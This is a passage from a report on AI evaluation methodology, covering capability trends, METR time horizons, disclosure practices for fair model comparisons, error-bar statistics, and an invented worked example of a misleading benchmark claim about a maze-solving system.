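The researchers also looked for a change in the rate of progress. The best-fitting break came in spring 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units, slightly short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average. The result is a reason to look more closely at 2024, but on its own it would be weak evidence of a speed-up.

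A single number for ability leaves out what each company's models are especially good at. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If a company improves only its models' vision, how much their scores rise depends on how many vision tests are in the collection.

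The choice of tests also affects how much weight each subject gets. The paper points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its subject's weight, even though the questions would be the same. The collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so the trend is for a mixture of tasks that researchers found interesting and easy to score. Many scores also came from outside sources that did not use the same harness for every model. Combining them averages out some of the differences, but it can't remove a bias that consistently favours newer models.

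### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a more concrete unit, the 50% time horizon. A model's horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4's was about four minutes. The horizon is not how long the model itself works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

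METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method used until mid-2026. METR paid professionals to attempt each task and took the geometric mean of the successful times (for one hour and four hours, this is two hours). Each model then attempted each task six times, and METR fitted a curve of this form to its results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are zero when the chance of success is 50%, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). If a model has a four-hour horizon and b is 0.6, it should succeed on about 65% of two-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour ones. It would reach 80% only on tasks as short as about 48 minutes, so a 50% horizon is little guide to the work one could safely leave to a model.

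The measure can saturate like any other test, because fitting the curve requires long tasks that the model fails. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but these soon proved too few. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a member of METR's staff, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

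In November 2026 METR published results on new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. In January 2026 Cotra guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, then in March called that guess much too conservative after seeing the result for Opus 4.6. The November figure is close to the original guess, though the tasks had changed. The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that its result alone was a poor reason to abandon the forecast.

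The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were double what it should be, every horizon would be too, but the number of months between doublings would stay the same. If the percentage error grew with the length of the task, the doubling time would also be wrong. This could happen if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

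Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in early horizons may have come from models crossing this range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and leading models passed this range long ago. METR also lacked valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra notes that this was more common for long tasks, which now matter most.

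Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon relative to a particular collection of tasks. METR's tasks were mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks were also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR likens its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, since someone who knows a project well would often be faster. For these reasons, METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs.

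### Work that is hard to score

The two methods broadly agree. Ability on the Rosetta scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. This agreement makes it unlikely that either trend is an accident of one test, but it is much weaker evidence of a trend in general capability, because both collections favour tasks that a program can mark.

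Companies can train models on tasks with automatically checkable answers by rewarding correct ones, so progress on these tasks may be unusually fast. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it might not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

METR's November tests included some of these harder cases. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these results show lower ability rather than a lack of progress.

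Data from real work point the same way. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates a much larger gap, with extrapolated horizons at 80% success 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. Naam's extrapolated figures are conversions from Epoch AI's index rather than METR's measurements, so errors in the conversion may account for part of the gap.

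Given METR's own warnings, a gap between its tasks and office work is to be expected. The gap is a bigger problem for people who use METR's graph to predict mass unemployment. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, posts that share the graph often suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The doubling time alone cannot support that forecast. If horizons at office work are a tenth as long but double just as fast, they are only about a year behind (3.3 doublings of 3.6 months each). If they double half as fast, the gap will keep growing. OpenAI's share of completed two-to-four-hour tasks, which was 23% in March, is one of the few public figures that anyone could use to begin to estimate how fast horizons at office work double.

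## Reporting a fair comparison

Apple's paper gave the number of seats in the boat for its River Crossing puzzles, so readers could work out that the larger puzzles were impossible. A report of a comparison should include enough detail for outsiders to find mistakes like this, which the people who ran the test may not suspect.

### What to disclose

Most published scores come with much less information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and checked whether each included the basic settings needed to rerun the test. It grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one setting. The limit on answer length, which caused much argument over the Tower of Hanoi, was missing from 95.6%. Some settings may have been in the original reports but lost when the results were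 added to the database, so the figures are better evidence of what a reader can easily find than of what testers wrote down.

A report that compares two systems should give the following for each of them.

| Disclose | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and test date | Whether the rival was current, and whether its maker has changed it since |
| Full prompt | Whether the wording put one system at a disadvantage |
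| Tools | Whether a system did the task itself or wrote a program to do it |
| Memory | How much of its earlier work each system could see |
| Limits on tokens, time and money | Whether a full answer would fit, and whether any run stopped early |
| Number of attempts | Whether one score is a single answer and the other a vote among 64 |
| Preparation for the task | Whether a system had practised on the same kind of item |
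| Effort spent on tuning | Whether a team worked on its own system for months and on the rival for an afternoon |
| Excluded items and failed runs | Whether the exclusions helped one side |

Tuning effort is hard to measure directly, but hours of work and the number of settings tried are reasonable substitutes. The number of settings matters even if none of them helps. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts, and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the 20 will score about 7 points too high on average. A team that gives its own system 20 tries and the rival system only one gives itself an average lead of about 7 points.

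The usual protection is to tune on some items and report the score on others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of ten government-backed members, lists failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes. It also recommends that testers record the settings they discarded. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final score, with a smaller share for tuning when the collection is very large. On a benchmark of 100 items, the suggested split would leave at most 30 for the score, too few to separate two similar systems.

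### The checklist and the official guidance

Bean and colleagues turned their review of 445 benchmarks into a checklist with eight parts:

1. Define the ability, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that ability, by checking whether things like the answer format affect the score.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task, and check their quality.
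4. If the items come from an older test, explain the changes and compare scores on the two.
5. Test for contamination and keep some items private.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty, and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors to see whether something other than the ability caused them.
8. Explain why the test is a valid measure of the ability, and discuss its limitations.

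Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. It does well on several items. For example, its makers wrote the problems from scratch and reported standard deviations over several runs. But they did not analyse the errors, and models later did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but that its link to logical reasoning needs more explanation. They accept that practical trade-offs will prevent some benchmarks from satisfying every item, and they recommend publishing the completed checklist with a reason for each item skipped.

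The checklist is for people who build tests, so it omits the model version, the prompt and the budget. Official guidance covers these better. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft called AI 800-2 for people who run automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its three parts, which cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network built on that draft in July, asking testers to keep full logs and to record the model version, the company serving the model, the prompt templates and the scoring rules. Its document leaves out how to interpret results, which is where most of the disputes in earlier sections arose. It also leaves out tests of agents, which the NIST draft includes.

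*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and its settings, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. Neither ISED's list nor the checklist includes how much tuning each system received, which is a serious gap when a team compares its own product with someone else's.

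The advice also conflicts in places. The International Network insists on the same scoring for every model but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. It therefore accepts both ideas of fairness in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute, for different purposes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers would make several runs a basic requirement, and used five per task in their own work. They also want testers to release full transcripts, while ISED thinks testers must withhold a large share of the items to limit contamination. Testers can partly satisfy both by publishing transcripts for the items that are already public.

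### Error bars

A system's score on a sample of items will differ by chance from its score on all items of that kind. If two systems take separate samples of n items and get shares p₁ and p₂ right, the 95% margin on the gap between them is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

If researchers repeated the whole comparison many times, the observed gap plus or minus its 95% margin of error would include the true gap about 95% of the time. For scores of 80% and 75%, the gap is 5 points, and the margin depends on the number of benchmark items.

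| Items per system | Margin on the gap | Plausible true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23 points | −18 to 28 |
| 100 | 12 points | −7 to 17 |
| 500 | 5 points | 0 to 10 |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 1 to 9 |

The system that scored 75% could easily be the better one if the test had 100 items, but probably isn't if it had 1,000. A team planning a test needs more items than the table may suggest, because luck can also make a real gap look smaller. The team would need about 1,100 items per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points at these scores.

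ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better, because the two intervals overlap. That conclusion is right in this case, but intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. On 1,000 items, scores of 80% and 84% have intervals of about 77.5% to 82.5% and 81.7% to 86.3%. These overlap slightly, but the 4-point gap exceeds the 95% margin of error for the difference, which is 3.4 points.

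Giving both systems the same items usually makes a comparison more precise, because items that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. Suppose systems A and B take the same 100 items with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 73 | 7 |
| A wrong | 2 | 18 |

A scores 80% and B scores 75%, as before. But on 91 of the items they did equally well, so the comparison depends on the other nine, which A won 7 to 2. The margin is now

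1.96 × √(7 + 2 − (7 − 2)²/100) ÷ 100 = 5.8 points

That is half the margin for separate samples, but still slightly more than the gap. With 1,000 items and the same pattern, the gap would still be 5 points, but the margin would be 1.8. Readers can do this calculation only if the report gives item-by-item results, or at least the four numbers in the table.

### What repeated runs add

A model's answers vary somewhat even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, as the International Network warns. Repeating the test averages out this variation, but it can't make up for having few items. For k runs on each of n items,

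standard error = √((B + W/k)/n)

B is the variance between items, and W is the variance between runs on the same item. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the score, about half the 95% margin. If a model scores 80% on 100 items, with B = 0.10 and W = 0.06, one run has a standard error of 4.0 points, and averaging five runs reduces it only to 3.3. Counting the five runs as 500 separate items would give 1.8, which is much too small.

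The right figure also depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the document AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. For a claim about these 100 items only, B drops out of the formula and five runs have a standard error of 1.1 points. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they would differ on similar new questions.

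Repeated runs also show whether a system fails on the same items each time. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies, but answered each table question more consistently. Princeton University researchers point out that users can work around a fixed set of failures but not around failures that come and go. In their tests of 14 models, reliability improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025.

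These formulas account only for random error. If a harness hides information from one system, the error will be in the same direction on every run, and adding more items will not reduce it.

### An invented announcement

The company, system and figures in this example are invented. Thornfield announces that Burrow, its 30-million-parameter system, beats a leading language model at text mazes by 88% to 12%, and adds that small systems can now "out-plan" much larger ones.

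Each maze has 64 rooms, and the player has 150 moves to get from the starting room to the exit. The program describes only the current room, as in "A stone room with exits north and east", and the player types a direction. After some complaints, Thornfield publishes a fuller report, and we can go through the checks.

Thornfield measured how often two systems escaped from 200 mazes. "Out-plan" is a claim about a named ability, which is three levels above that measurement in the table of claims near the start of this report.

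The mazes have no loops, so a player can always find the exit by taking the next passage clockwise from the one it came in by and turning back at dead ends. This rule uses each of the 63 passages between the 64 rooms at most twice, so the player will reach the exit within 126 moves. Since a rule that involves no planning scores 100%, a score of 88% is not evidence of planning.

The program ended 30 of the language model's runs because the model replied with a sentence, such as "I'll go north", instead of one word. This was unfair, but it can't explain the result, because the model would have scored only 27% even if all 30 runs had succeeded.

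Thornfield started with 220 mazes and dropped 20 on which Burrow crashed. Counting those crashes as failures lowers Burrow's score to 80% (176 of 220). The language model escaped from three of the 20, so its score stays at 12%. The margin of error on the original 76-point gap is only about 6 points, so luck doesn't explain it. But Thornfield trained Burrow only once, and a second training run might have turned out differently.

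Burrow was trained on two million mazes from the same program that made the test mazes. The language model had no such training and was already two versions out of date. Thornfield spent four months on Burrow and one afternoon on the language model's prompt. Random play scores 10%, a baseline Thornfield did not report.

**The conditions.** Burrow keeps a record of its moves. The language model sees only the current room and can't leave itself notes.

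When outsiders test Burrow on mazes with loops, it escapes from 23% of them. Its skill barely carries over to slightly different mazes, so its benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it plans on other tasks. The announcement covers a single date, so it can't show that small systems are catching up.

The verdict on Burrow depends most on its training. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Burrow plans well in general. After two million practice mazes, Burrow would probably score this high either way, say with a 95% chance if it plans well in general and a 90% chance if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, and the 20% becomes 21%. If Burrow had never seen a maze, it might have only a 5% chance of such a score without general planning ability. The ratio would then be 19, and the 20% would become 83%. None of the other facts makes nearly as much difference. Giving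 the language model a better memory, for instance, would not change Burrow's score.

The evidence supports this sentence: "After training on two million mazes of this kind, Burrow escaped from 80% of 220 new ones, compared with 12% for a general model with no such training and no record of its moves, and 100% for a simple rule." The rule is therefore the best choice of the three for escaping such mazes.

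### The opposite claim

A sceptic reads the same announcement and concludes from the 12% that the leading model cannot plan. The model's lack of memory is decisive in judging that conclusion, and the training hardly matters.

Many of the rooms have identical descriptions, so even a perfect planner that forgot each room on leaving it could do little more than wander. The model scored 12%, and its difference from the 10% for random play could be due to chance. A model that can plan would score about the same as one that cannot, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

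Suppose Thornfield runs the test again with a record of past moves in the prompt, and the model escapes from 83% of the mazes. This removes the sceptic's evidence, but it doesn't show that the model can plan, since the clockwise rule does better without planning. If the model had scored 15% even with the record, that would count against it, but only as evidence that one model failed to explore systematically in one game. Exploring systematically is a different ability from planning, and a claim that such models cannot plan would need a further argument about how they work.

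The original result supports only the claim that, without a record of its moves, the model escaped about as often as a player who chose exits at random. In a better test of planning, every player would get a printed map of a whole maze with loops and have to find the shortest route. Each player would then have the information it needs, and would have to compare routes before moving.

### Who should run the comparison

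Developers know how to get the best from their own systems, but they have an interest in the outcome and tend to document their results poorly. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which they had results from both the developer and an outside tester. On average, the outsiders' records contained only 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained none.

A second set of results can expose problems that a single report would not. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of pairs had a score from only one party. They could compare figures from different organisations in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the figures differed by more than 5%. The 5% threshold isn't adjusted for sample size, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

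Outsiders can also keep test items secret, and ISED considers impartial third parties well suited to this. NIST has begun to do something similar. Its AI Technology Evaluation grades models on exclusive data, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will start with models that handle both images and text. However, private methods and data are harder for others to scrutinise, as Ghosh (2026) points out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*.

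Independence doesn't prevent mistakes, either. ARC Prize had no product to sell, but OpenAI's staff, rather than its own, noticed how much the foundation's harness was discarding. The best way to compare two companies' systems is probably for an outsider to hold the test items and run both systems, after each company has approved the set-up for its own. Under this arrangement, the language model's maker would have spotted Burrow's advantage in memory almost at once. Makers should have to raise objections before they see any scores, because otherwise a company could keep objecting until it liked the result. The outsider should publish any objections it rejects.

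### What small teams can afford

Strict rules favour large companies. If each move in Thornfield's mazes costs one cent, running the language model once on 220 mazes costs up to $330, and five runs cost up to $1,650. That is manageable, but requiring five runs on ARC-AGI-3, where one run of GPT-6 Astra cost at least $17,000, would exclude most universities. The International Network admits that it has not yet settled which of its practices testers with little money should put first.

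Reuel and colleagues note that checklists take a lot of effort, often repeat work done elsewhere, and have not been widely adopted in the past. Their system fills in what it can from existing records and shows readers what is missing, without giving a grade. Shared tasks and software also help, because teams that reuse them can spend their time checking results.

Much of the disclosure table takes little effort to complete. Thornfield already knew about the training mazes, the missing memory and the 20 exclusions, and could have reported them in a paragraph. Small teams have no good excuse for leaving out facts like these. Repeated runs, human baselines and retests of the newest models are expensive, so it is reasonable to require them only when the claim depends on them.

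A team with a fixed budget should usually add more items before more repeats, if more items are available. In the earlier example, 500 answers spread over 100 items gave a standard error of 3.3 points, while one answer to each of 500 items would give 1.8. Thornfield can easily add new mazes because a program generates them. A few repeats on a small subset would still be worthwhile to see how consistent the system is.

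A team that lacks the resources to test the rival fairly can leave it out. The team can support the claim "Burrow escapes from 80% of new mazes of the kind it trained on" by testing Burrow on the 220 mazes and comparing it with the clockwise rule, without testing a language model.
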